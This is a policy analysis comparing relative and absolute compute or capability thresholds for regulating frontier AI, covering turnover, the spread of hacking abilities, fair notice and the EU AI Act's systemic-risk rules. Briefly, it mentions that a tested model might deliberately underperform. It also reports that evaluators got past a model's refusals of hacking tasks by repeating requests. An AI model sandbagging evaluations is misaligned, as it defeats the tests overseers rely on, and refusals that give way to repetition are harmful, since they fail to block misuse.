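A regulator that mainly examines models before or at release has to plan for the number of new models covered, which a margin keeps steadier when growth changes. If the regulator mostly supervises models already in use, for example by handling incident reports, the top-k rule makes the number of models more predictable.

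Epoch AI's data give some idea of the turnover under a top-k rule. In its database, Epoch AI labels a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute at its release. For a study of how long training runs last, it used the top five instead, and found 38 such language models released after 2020 whose training time it could estimate. Even spread over all of 2021 to 2026, that is more than six a year, under a rule that never covers more than five models at once. The real rate was higher, since the count leaves out models with unknown training times. The simplified model predicts about nine a year at 4.1-fold growth.

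### When the leader jumps

These calculations assume smooth growth, but the cutoff under a margin rule rises with every jump by the leader. Suppose that K, the eleventh model, which developer 1 added to the invented list, had used 400 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 200 × 10^26. With a margin of one order of magnitude, its release would raise the cutoff from 5 to 40 × 10^26 FLOP. The rule would go from covering five models from four developers to covering only K and A, both from developer 1. The top three by compute would be K, A and B, still from two developers. The fixed American threshold would cover nine models from six developers.

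If the largest runs of the three developers that dropped out grow fourfold a year and developer 1 trains nothing bigger, developer 2 returns within about three months, developer 3 after 14 months and developer 4 after 16. With a buffer that sets the exit level 1.5 orders of magnitude below the leader, only models below about 12.6 × 10^26 FLOP would leave, so B and C would stay and developer 2 would never drop out. Developers 3 and 4 would still drop out. A developer might time a large run to make its rivals or itself drop out for a while, but a jump has the same effect when nobody intends it.

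Grok 3 caused a similar jump in February 2025. Before its release, the largest run with a numerical estimate on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. With a margin of one order of magnitude, the cutoff would have been 5 × 10^24, below all 18 listed models with estimates that had been released by then. Grok 3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. Seventeen of the 18 would have dropped out, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, which were among the most capable models of the previous year. The remaining model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, is only 9% above the new cutoff, a margin much smaller than the uncertainty of its estimate. Counting only models with estimates, the number of developers covered would have fallen from eleven to two, xAI and Google.

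The gap closed quickly after Grok 3. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 later the same month and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, both above the new cutoff. Counting Meta's unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth, five developers were within the margin by the middle of the year. But a law that required safety reports only for models within the margin at release would have exempted any model released below the cutoff in the meantime. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch estimates was trained with 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, would have been exempt because it came out about a week after Grok 3. If it had come out just before Grok 3, it would have been well above the cutoff.

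Freezing the reference for three months, as Kumar and Manning suggest, would have kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet within the rule but only delayed the drop for the older models. A drafter who wants to avoid a sudden drop could use a reference that depends less on a single model, such as the average of the three largest. In the invented example, that average after K's release is 160 × 10^26 FLOP, and the cutoff of 16 × 10^26 would cover K, A, B and C. The drawback is that the cutoff follows the largest model less closely. Before K's release, the average was only 33 × 10^26, so the same rule would have covered F as well as A to E.

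### Models, developers and workload

The number of companies can change a lot even when the number of models stays constant. The 33 models on the mid-2025 list came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A top-ten rule could therefore fill all ten places with models from a few companies that release often. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models for 2025, of which OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, while most other organizations released four or fewer. A rule covering the top three developers would keep the number of companies at three, but the number of models would depend on how often those companies released one.

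Whether a legislature should hold the number of models or the number of developers steady depends on the duties it imposes. If each model needs a safety report, the work grows with the number of models, while an annual audit of a company's safety procedures takes about the same effort whether the company has released two models or ten. California's law already splits its duties in a similar way, by placing the strictest ones on large developers. For company-wide audits, fixing the number of developers keeps the workload steadier, and a margin in compute gives the worst guarantee, as K shows.

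The number of models a percentile rule covers depends on the total number of models, which forecasters disagree about. The top 5% of notable models in 2030 would be 3, 8 or 16 models, depending on the Epoch scenario. Epoch's median scenario assumes that the number of notable models with a compute estimate will grow by 18% a year, but Stanford HAI reports that the total number of notable models fell from 119 in 2023 to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. Some of this fall may disappear as the database is updated, since a model can take years to collect the citations that make it notable. On these counts, the top 5% would have been six models in 2023 and five in each of the next two years, so a percentile rule would have covered a nearly constant number of models while the total was not growing.

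The counts also leave out many models that a regulator may have to look at. Epoch AI counts a model only if it has its own new training run, so it counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built by training V3 further, as one. Guidelines for the EU AI Act treat a modified model as a separate one if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A regulator with a lower threshold would count more models under every rule in the table, even if the number of large training runs stayed the same.

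## Whether danger depends on a model's rank or on its absolute abilities

Keeping the number of supervised models steady is useful only if they are the models that need supervision. A relative rule chooses them by their rank among the models that exist at the time. The argument for using rank is that the leading models are the most likely to have undiscovered dangerous abilities. But a model that can do serious harm can still do so after a better model appears.

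### The argument for following the leaders

Supporters of relative coverage argue that because governments can examine only a limited number of models, they should focus on the leading ones and move on when the leaders change. On this view, the newest and most capable models carry the most severe unknown risks, while the models behind them become better understood and society adapts to them.

Few people dispute that regulators have limited capacity. Kumar and Manning warn that a government that underestimates how many models its threshold will cover may fail to build the capacity to enforce its rules. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, asks how the EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, will divide its scarce resources. Caputo thinks European regulators have probably counted on tracking a few well-known companies, so that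 the Commission can decide the law covers each new OpenAI model, for example. If Caputo is right, Europe already applies an informal relative rule alongside its fixed threshold. Caputo expects this arrangement to stop working if progress depends less on larger training runs, because many more companies could then produce frontier models.

Limited government capacity mainly restricts testing, so it is a weaker reason to apply other rules only to the top-ranked models. A government that can test only ten models could still require the developers of a hundred to protect their models' parameters from theft and report serious incidents.

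The claim that new risks appear first in the leading models has support from a simple economic model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write a model's performance p as a function of the money i that its developer invests in training compute:

p = f(i)

Over time, chips get cheaper and algorithms need less computation, which has two effects. The investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls (the access effect), and a given investment yields better performance (the performance effect). Small developers can therefore reach levels that only the richest once could, but the richest developers also improve and reach each new level first. If dangerous abilities require high performance, they will first appear in the models of the largest investors.

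How quickly training costs fall matters for regulation. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of roughly 3.8-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach the leader's present level in about 1.7 years without spending more, and one with a hundredth of the budget would do so in about 3.5 years. These figures come from a single image task and may not hold for language models.

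*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed covering models that could have dangerous abilities, not only those that demonstrably do, because nobody can reliably predict when a particular ability will emerge. As a starting point, it suggested looking at general-purpose models that advance the state of the art. Recent tests fit this view. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes two April 2026 models from leading developers, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as showing some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since the institute began tracking it in 2023.

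The third step is that older models become less worrying. It draws on Heim and Koessler's reasons for raising a threshold, mainly that regulators learn which models are harmless and that society adapts. They add that AI may come to help defenders more than attackers. They therefore treat gains in algorithmic efficiency as an upper limit on how fast a compute threshold needs to fall. Better defenses could slow the fall or reverse it.

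Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a regulator accepts more risk if it raises a compute threshold only because cheaper chips have brought too many developers above it, since a model trained with a given amount of compute is no less capable when chips are cheaper. A relative rule raises its cutoff whenever the leading model improves, even if nobody has learned that the models below the cutoff are safe.

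Pilz and colleagues describe how leading developers could help society adapt by using their best models for defense, for instance to find and repair software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest investors helps to address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Defenders would have to act after a leading developer discovers a harmful ability and before that ability spreads to everyone else.

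### Models that stay dangerous after others overtake them

A rule based on rank can stop covering a model that is still dangerous. Suppose that any model scoring 85 or more could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The invented model G, which scored 86, dropped out of the six-point margin when K's release raised the cutoff. G could still help an amateur make such a weapon, but its developer no longer has any duties under the rule.

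If the danger line is at 65, all ten of the original models are past it. A top-three rule by score covers A, B and D but leaves out the other seven, each of which could help cause a mass-casualty attack. If the line is instead at 95, no model can do serious harm. The rule still burdens the developers of the top three, and would do so however harmless the whole field was. An absolute threshold at the danger line would cover all ten models in the first case and none in the second.

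A defender of relative rules can reply that a regulator with the staff to examine three models cannot examine ten, wherever the danger line is. That is a reason to examine the three most dangerous models first, but not to exempt the rest from duties that need no examination. The defender has a better reply to the second case, which is that nobody knows in practice where the line is, and governments find out by testing the most capable models. The burden on three companies yields that information, but the information becomes less valuable if repeated tests find no danger and each new leading model is only slightly better than the last.

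How often the first problem would arise depends on how quickly society adapts. Let D be the danger line, which rises as defenses improve. A margin rule, with its cutoff d points below the best score S*, covers every model past that line as long as:

S* − D ≤ d

If the best score rises by g points a year and defenses raise the danger line by h points a year, a rule with a margin of d points starts to miss dangerous models d / (g − h) years after the leader crosses the line. With a margin of six points and a best score that rises six points a year, this takes one year if defenses do not improve and two years if they raise the line by three points a year. If the line rises as fast as the best score, the rule never starts to miss dangerous models. A relative rule therefore relies on an assumption about how fast defenses improve, which has nothing to do with the models in the ranking.

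The dispute also affects which way a compute threshold should move. Someone who thinks danger depends on absolute abilities will want the threshold to fall as algorithms improve, so that it keeps matching the same level of ability. Anderljung and colleagues considered a threshold that falls by a formula tied to new models' results on standard benchmarks. A relative threshold instead rises with the largest training run. Suppose that both start at 10^26 FLOP, that training runs grow fourfold a year, and that the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months. After two years, the relative threshold would be about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP and the constant-ability threshold about 1.6 × 10^25, a hundredfold difference, and models trained with an amount of compute between the two would meet only the constant-ability threshold.

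Models can all become more capable without any change in rank. Heim and Koessler expect better methods of improving models after their main training run to raise absolute abilities but do little to change how models compare with others trained on far more or far less compute. If a new technique made every existing model much better at designing pathogens, a top-three list would stay the same.

Ranking by general ability also misses specialized systems. Anderljung and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to find the most toxic molecules it could. The system could do little else, but it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues would leave such narrow systems to other laws. Even for general-purpose models, they did not expect state-of-the-art performance to remain the right test. They wrote that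 once some systems with dangerous abilities exist, regulators should be able to recognize training runs likely to produce the same abilities in models that are not state of the art.

### How quickly abilities spread

Rank would be a better guide to danger if trailing models took many years to catch up, because defenders would have time to prepare. The best evidence on how long they take concerns open-weight models, which matter most to the argument because anyone can download their parameters and nobody can recall the copies.

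*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index and the day the open-weight model became available. Several flagship open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind at launch. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December. Short gaps also occurred in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability.

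These lags are much shorter than the 1.7 years that the simple calculation gives for a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget. Besides waiting for training to get cheaper, followers evidently raise their own spending, and they can learn from the leaders' models. However, Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be longer.

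Tests of hacking ability are a more direct guide to harm than general scores, which are only a rough one. AISI ran 70 short tasks, with up to five attempts at each, on leading open and closed models. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also used a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this test as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

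The narrowing is less certain than the size of the gap. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests, and cautions that the results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the April 2026 jumps. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

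A model six or seven months behind the leaders can still be capable enough to do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report on tests in which GLM-5.3 was given security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users in an update. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A top-three rule by capability would very probably have excluded GLM-5.3. The one-year margin in *Frontier AI Auditing* would have covered it at release but, if the frontier kept its pace, dropped it about five or six months later, while copies of the model were still in circulation.

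Safeguards do little to change this for open-weight models. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of the hacking tasks, AISI's testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open-weight model gives up these options at release.

The cost of using an ability also falls quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That price fell about 13-fold a year on average. It fell fastest just after a model first reached the score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 725-fold in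 less than 18 months, from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. The average rate would give a drop of about 47-fold over 18 months.

These prices are for running a model, not training one, and the benchmarks do not measure harmful abilities. But if the cost of misuse followed the same average, a task that cost an attacker $1 million when a model first made it possible would cost about $6,000 two years later. By then, the model doing it might rank far below the leader. The ability would therefore become available to the most people after the models that have it are no longer supervised, which is the opposite of what a relative rule assumes.

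Leading developers still matter because their models reached the new levels of hacking ability first, and early tests of those models gave defenders whatever notice they got. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, but four to seven months is a short time to repair every vulnerable system. A government that oversees only the leaders gets the warning but has no authority over the models that then make the threat widespread. For example, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing hacking risks in frontier models covers certain closed models but not yet open ones.

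### Comparing new models with cleared ones

A regulator could cover only models expected to surpass the most capable model that testing has cleared, instead of measuring from the leader. Anderljung and colleagues reason that if a model is safe, a model that performs worse should be safe too.

This rule handles both thought experiments well. If the danger line is at 95, testers clear A, which has the top score of 92, and the rule then covers none of the ten models until somebody trains a better one. If the line is at 65, testers clear none of the models, and the rule still covers all ten. K's release changes neither result, because only a successful test can move the reference.

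The drawback is that the number of covered models no longer stays constant. As long as every new leader passes its tests, the reference is the leader, and the rule covers only models that set new records. This was the case in 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues saw no sign that any general-purpose model had sufficiently dangerous abilities. Once a leader fails, the reference stays fixed, and every developer that catches up comes under supervision, as under an absolute threshold.

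Anderljung and colleagues doubted that the rule would work, because a new model can surpass a cleared one with less compute. Any difference from the cleared model may then make a new one risky, unless the regulator can tell trivial differences from important ones.

Suppose that testers clear E, which scored 80, and find that G, which scored 86, can help make a biological weapon. The rule then covers A, B, C, D and G. If testers next clear C, which scored 88, the reference rises above G's score, and the rule no longer covers a model they know to be dangerous. This happens because general scores do not rank models by danger. A law could fix this case by continuing to supervise every model that fails a test, but that would not help with a model as dangerous as G that had not been tested.

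Clearing a model is also difficult. Heim and Koessler point out that it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, so tests may often miss abilities that are there. Developers might choose convenient tests, and a model might deliberately underperform. A cleared model can also become more capable later, as people find better ways to use it. To allow for this, Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could add a safety buffer of about an order of magnitude in compute. Applied to clearances, such a buffer would mean clearing a model only if one trained with ten times the compute would probably also be harmless, which few tests can show.

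Anderljung and colleagues also point out that, under any rule with a compute cutoff, a developer could release the weights of a model just below the cutoff, and somebody else could train it further until it passed. They suggest minimal requirements for releasing the weights of models one or two orders of magnitude below the cutoff.

### Covering unfamiliar models

A definition could also cover the models that regulators do not yet understand, whatever their rank. The Institute for Law & AI calls this an epistemic element in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. A model would leave the category once regulators understood it well enough.

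American chemicals law works in a similar way. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, companies need permission to make a "new chemical substance". The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the United States, and any substance not on the list counts as new. The agency knows about the substances on the list, but some of them are hazardous.

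An epistemic definition of frontier AI would have the same limitation. It addresses unknown risks, so known risks would need separate rules. In the invented example, if testers found that G could help make a biological weapon, they would understand G better than before, and an epistemic definition alone would then stop covering it. The main difference from a rule based on cleared models is that such a rule stops covering a model only if the test results are good.

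The institute worries that the definition would be hard to apply. A regulator would probably need either a proxy for unknown abilities or a legal process for sorting models into familiar and unfamiliar ones. Compute has already served as such a proxy. The institute notes that the most capable models had used at most 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a model above the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's order would have been unfamiliar. A fixed threshold stops being a useful proxy once several companies have passed it, but a compute margin of zero could remain one, because it would cover only training runs that use more compute than any before.

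The comparison with chemicals is also imperfect. A chemical has a fixed structure, so an official can check whether it is on a list. But every training run produces a different model, and fine-tuning or new tools can change what a familiar model does. An inventory of AI models would have to specify how similar a model must be to a listed one to count as the same. A strict test would count almost every release as new and give the regulator more work than a fixed threshold would, while a loose test could miss small changes with large effects. Shevlane and colleagues left the same question open when they required a frontier model to differ from existing ones.

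### Which risks follow rank

Danger depends on a model's rank for some risks and on its absolute abilities for others. Rank matters a good deal for abilities that nobody has discovered yet, because a model that goes well beyond all earlier ones is the most likely to do something unforeseen. Testing the tenth model with about the same abilities teaches regulators less. For these risks, a relative or epistemic rule directs regulators to the models they can learn the most from. Novelty is a better criterion than rank when the two differ, such as when a smaller model uses an unfamiliar design.

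In cybersecurity, danger depends partly on how attackers' tools compare with defenders'. If defenders use the best model to find and repair weaknesses first, an older model can do less harm. Pilz and colleagues see similar relative advantages when AI systems compete directly, as in financial trading. But the risk to a particular target depends on how the attacker's model compares with that target's defenses. A hospital that has not updated its software is as vulnerable to last year's model as it was last year, so a model's low rank reduces the risk only where defenders have acted.

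Biological weapons fit the relative view worst. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favor the attacker, so that even a superior model would not provide a good defense. There may also be a point beyond which more ability hardly matters. Their example is programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further progress matters little and small developers can catch up. Similarly, once a model can guide an amateur through every step of making a pathogen, a better model adds little to the danger, and ten such models in ten companies are more dangerous than one. Pilz and colleagues want governments to respond early to a proven ability of this kind and be ready to restrict its spread. A relative rule could do that only if it also covered every model with that ability, whatever its rank.

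## Whether developers can know in advance that they are covered

Even a definition that selects the right models works badly if developers cannot tell whether it applies to them. A developer can check an absolute compute threshold using only its own figures, but to apply a relative definition it also needs to know about its rivals' models, which may be secret or unfinished. This uncertainty is lopsided, because a new or hidden model usually removes other models from coverage and seldom adds any. A regulator could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing the cutoff on fixed dates, though the rule would then follow the frontier less closely.

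### Legal certainty and fair notice

Most legal systems require that people be able to find out what the law demands before the state punishes them for breaking it. European law calls this principle legal certainty, and EU courts apply it most strictly to rules with financial consequences. In the United States, constitutional due process includes a right to fair notice, and courts can strike down a penal law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand. Both principles allow laws to change, but a company that takes reasonable care should be able to work out its legal position in time to act on it.

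Uncertainty about a law's scope is harmful even if nobody goes to court. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, some companies comply with rules that do not apply to them, out of caution, while others break rules by accident and are punished. The public gets less protection and pays for more enforcement and litigation.

Developers have faced greater legal risk in Europe since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect. The Commission can now inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

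How early a developer needs to know whether it is covered depends on the duty. A duty to protect a model's parameters from theft during training is of little use if the developer learns only at release that the duty applied. A duty to publish a safety report requires the developer to know early enough to run the tests. A duty to report incidents continues while people use the model, so the developer also needs to know how long it will stay covered.

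### Before training, at release and afterward

Under an absolute compute threshold, developers can tell at all three points whether they are covered, since they can estimate their own compute in advance. Heim and Koessler prefer easily measured quantities partly for their legal certainty, although they note that there is no standard method for measuring training compute. Measurement disputes matter only to developers near the threshold. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, observe that companies' compute usually differs by orders of magnitude, so most will know which side of the threshold they are on.

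Under a compute margin, whether a planned model will be covered depends on what the leader does before the comparison date. For the ten invented models, a margin of one order of magnitude puts the cutoff at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so if developer 6 plans a run of 10 × 10^26, the rule will cover the new model as long as nothing else changes. But if K, with its 200 × 10^26 FLOP, comes out first, the cutoff rises to 20 × 10^26 and the rule will not cover developer 6's model.

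If developer 6 instead plans a run of 4 × 10^26, it can be sure that the margin rule will not cover the new model, because the cutoff cannot fall as long as the law measures from the largest model to date. A developer can therefore be unsure only about runs between the present cutoff and the cutoff at release. At growth of four- to fivefold a year, the cutoff roughly doubles in six months, so a developer planning that far ahead would be unsure about runs between the present cutoff and about twice that level. A sudden jump widens the range. K would raise the cutoff fourfold, and Grok 3 would have raised it about ninefold in February 2025.

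Under a top-k rule, too, new models can push a model out of coverage but cannot bring it in. Under a top-three rule by compute, a planned run of 10 × 10^26 FLOP would rank below A, B and C, so the rule cannot cover the new model unless a developer withdraws a larger one. A run of 25 × 10^26 FLOP would take third place today and lose it when K appears.

Under a margin rule, a developer needs to forecast only the largest model, whereas under a top-k rule it needs to know about every model likely to rank near place k, including those much smaller than the largest. However, one new release can raise the top-k cutoff no higher than the size of the model previously in place k − 1, since that model can drop no further than place k. K's release would raise the size of the third-largest model by half, from 20 to 30 × 10^26 FLOP, while quadrupling the margin's cutoff. A top-k cutoff therefore tends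 to move in smaller and more frequent steps.

Under rules based on capability, a developer also doesn't know in advance how its new model will score. Heim and Koessler say forecasts of model capabilities are likely to be highly unreliable, given how much forecasters disagree. At release, the developer can test its own model and, if it has access, its rivals' models.

| Rule | Before training | At release | Afterward |
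|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute compute threshold | Known, except close to the line | Known | Stable unless lawmakers move the figure or the developer adds compute |
| Margin in compute | Certain only for runs below the present cutoff | Known if the leader's compute is public | Ends if the leader pulls far enough ahead |
| Top k by compute | Certain only if k larger models already exist | Known if the compute of models near place k is public | Ends when enough larger models appear |
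| Margin or top k by capability | Uncertain, since the developer must forecast its own score too | Known once the relevant models have taken the same tests | Ends as better models appear |

The last column applies if the regulator keeps rechecking each model. If a model instead keeps the status it had at release, the developer knows its duties for as long as it offers the model, under any of the rules. But the number of supervised models then grows every year, as calculated earlier.

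Under continuous rechecking, a company can also lose coverage and regain it later. After the 400 × 10^26 FLOP version of K's release, developer 3 would fall outside the margin rule and be covered again after 14 months. In the meantime, it would have to decide whether to keep its compliance staff. A buffer makes such interruptions rarer, and a minimum period of coverage, such as a year, would make them easier to plan for.

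### When the reference is secret

The calculations above assume that developers know the size of existing models. Leading companies have largely stopped publishing the figures outsiders need to work it out, and their best models may not be public. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

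If a law counts internal models, a rival cannot calculate the cutoff under a margin rule. Suppose developer 1 has told only the regulator about K. Developer 3 sees A as the largest model, puts the cutoff at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and concludes that the law covers D, its 8 × 10^26 FLOP model. The true cutoff is 20 × 10^26 FLOP, so D is exempt. Developer 3 spends money on duties it does not have but does not break the law.

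Any error a hidden model causes will lead a developer to think it is covered when it is not, because a hidden model can only raise the cutoff or push other models down the ranking. This weakens the objection that relative rules deny fair notice by penalizing people who had no chance to know the law. A developer can avoid penalties by calculating from public models and complying whenever it might be covered. It may then pay for compliance the rule does not require, which would burden a small company more than a large one.

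Wrong estimates can be more dangerous. Outsiders' best estimates can be off by a factor of three. Suppose they put the largest model at 6 × 10^26 FLOP when the true figure is 2 × 10^26. If the cutoff is a tenth of the largest model's compute, a developer with a model of 4 × 10^25 would calculate a cutoff of 6 × 10^25 and consider itself exempt, although the true cutoff is 2 × 10^25. Fining that developer would be hard to reconcile with fair notice, since it relied on the best public information. A law could avoid this problem by making the regulator's announced cutoff the binding one.

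Anyone with access to a rival's product can run a benchmark on it, but outsiders can't count the operations in its training run. A reference point based on the measured scores of released models is therefore easier for other developers to check than one based on compute, but it leaves out the internal models that may be the most dangerous.

The Biden administration tried another way of making the reference visible. Its AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule from January 2025, restricted exports of the parameters of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, but exempted those less powerful than the best open-weight model. Rivals can download and test an open-weight model, so its abilities are not secret, although its developer may not disclose its training compute. The rule was never tested in practice, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two days before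 most of the requirements were due to apply, that it would rescind the framework.

### The moving definition in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act combines a relative definition with an absolute figure. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the "most advanced" general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (Article 51(2)). The Commission must amend the thresholds when this is necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art" (Article 51(3)). A developer whose model exceeds the threshold may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk (Article 52(2)).

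Heim and Koessler argue that Article 3(64) refers to "a moving set of models", namely those at or above the frontier at any given time. If the legislators had meant the frontier on a particular date, such as the day the law entered into force, they would have named the date for legal certainty. Heim and Koessler conclude that the 10^25 figure must also move with the frontier.

The Act can also be read as referring to a fixed level. The word "recorded" could refer to capabilities on record when the EU adopted the law. Article 51(3) lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as example reasons for changing the thresholds. Better algorithms call for a lower threshold if the law targets a fixed level of ability. The article does not mention leading developers training larger models, which is the most obvious reason to move a threshold with the frontier. A fixed level would also provide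 more legal certainty, since a developer can prepare for it more easily than for one that its rivals keep changing.

The European Commission has adopted the moving interpretation. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), it expects the level of high-impact capabilities to change over time and "does not consider it to refer to a fixed level of capabilities". The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces these rules and will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so developers have good reason to plan around them.

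The choice between the two readings matters most for models that would have led the field a few years ago. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 and it performs about as well as the best models of early 2024. The company has a good argument under the moving reading that its model is not among the most advanced, but under the fixed reading the model has, and will always have, high-impact capabilities.

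The relative definition also applies to models below the presumption's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to the guidelines, a model belongs to the systemic-risk category as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, and its developer must then comply. An efficient model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore qualify if it matched the best models. Its developer would have to judge this without an official margin, list of benchmarks or comparison date. Article 51 calls for appropriate technical tools, indicators and benchmarks, which the Commission is supposed to specify in delegated acts (rules it adopts under powers given by the legislators).

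The Act limits the problem of secret reference models. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, so an unreleased model in a laboratory should not count among the "most advanced general-purpose AI models". The exclusion is less clear for a model that a company uses commercially every day without selling it, for example to write the code of its other products.

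### Rebuttal and designation

Under a fixed compute threshold, a developer can calculate before training whether a model will be covered. The European Commission wants developers to estimate a model's compute before the large training run begins, because they have to plan and reserve chips by then anyway. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and the method used. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute, since later training counts toward the total. An annex to the Commission's guidelines gives two estimation methods, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's design.

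A developer that wants to rebut the presumption submits its arguments with the notification. It has to use benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, to show that its model does not or will not match the most advanced ones. The European Commission also advises including details such as the model's architecture, number of parameters and training data. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question. Promising safeguards does not help rebut the presumption, because the Commission regards them as ways of managing a systemic risk that still exists.

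The Commission asks whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, and it considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Because the comparison is made at notification, the developer does not have to predict what its rivals will release during its training run. But the test is stricter for a developer that notifies early. Suppose the best existing model scores 92, and a developer expects its own to score 91 in eight months, when the leader will probably score 97. The new model is close to the best one available at notification, although it will be well behind the leader at release.

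Rebuttal makes the fixed threshold partly relative, but only at the developer's request. A training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP uses about 4% of the compute of the largest known run, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If a definition covered only models within one order of magnitude of the largest run, the developer would have no duties and nothing to prove. Under the AI Act, it must notify the Commission and comply with the duties for systemic-risk models while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission intends to reject them, the developer has the right to see a draft decision and respond. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when the developer is notified of the decision.

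Under this arrangement, developers know they must comply until the Commission releases them, but they have to pay for compliance while it decides. Doubtful cases under a margin rule are costly for the same reason. The AI Act puts the developer of every model above 10^25 FLOP in this position, while a margin rule does so only for developers of models near the cutoff.

The European Commission can reverse its acceptance of a rebuttal if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the developer must notify the Commission again when they do. A developer could bring an exempt model back under the rules by greatly improving it with further training, because the Commission treats all later development by the same company as part of the same model's life cycle. A rival's progress should not cause a reversal, since a higher frontier only strengthens the case for exemption.

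If a model below the threshold is designated, the duties start when the Commission informs the developer, so designation gives better notice than the general definition. After six months, the developer may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons, and it may ask again six months after a refusal. The guidelines include no similar procedure for a model that entered the category through the compute presumption and has since fallen far behind, even though the category's definition moves with the frontier.

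Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Such a list would give developers concrete examples of what the Commission means by "most advanced". No designation or accepted rebuttal seems to have become public by December 2026, so the guidelines are the main evidence of how the Commission will decide.

### A fixed figure that everybody expects to change

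The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in December 2026, although the Commission had considered changing it for more than a year. It planned to brief member states on an update at a September 2025 meeting, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a report for the regulatory news service MLex. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

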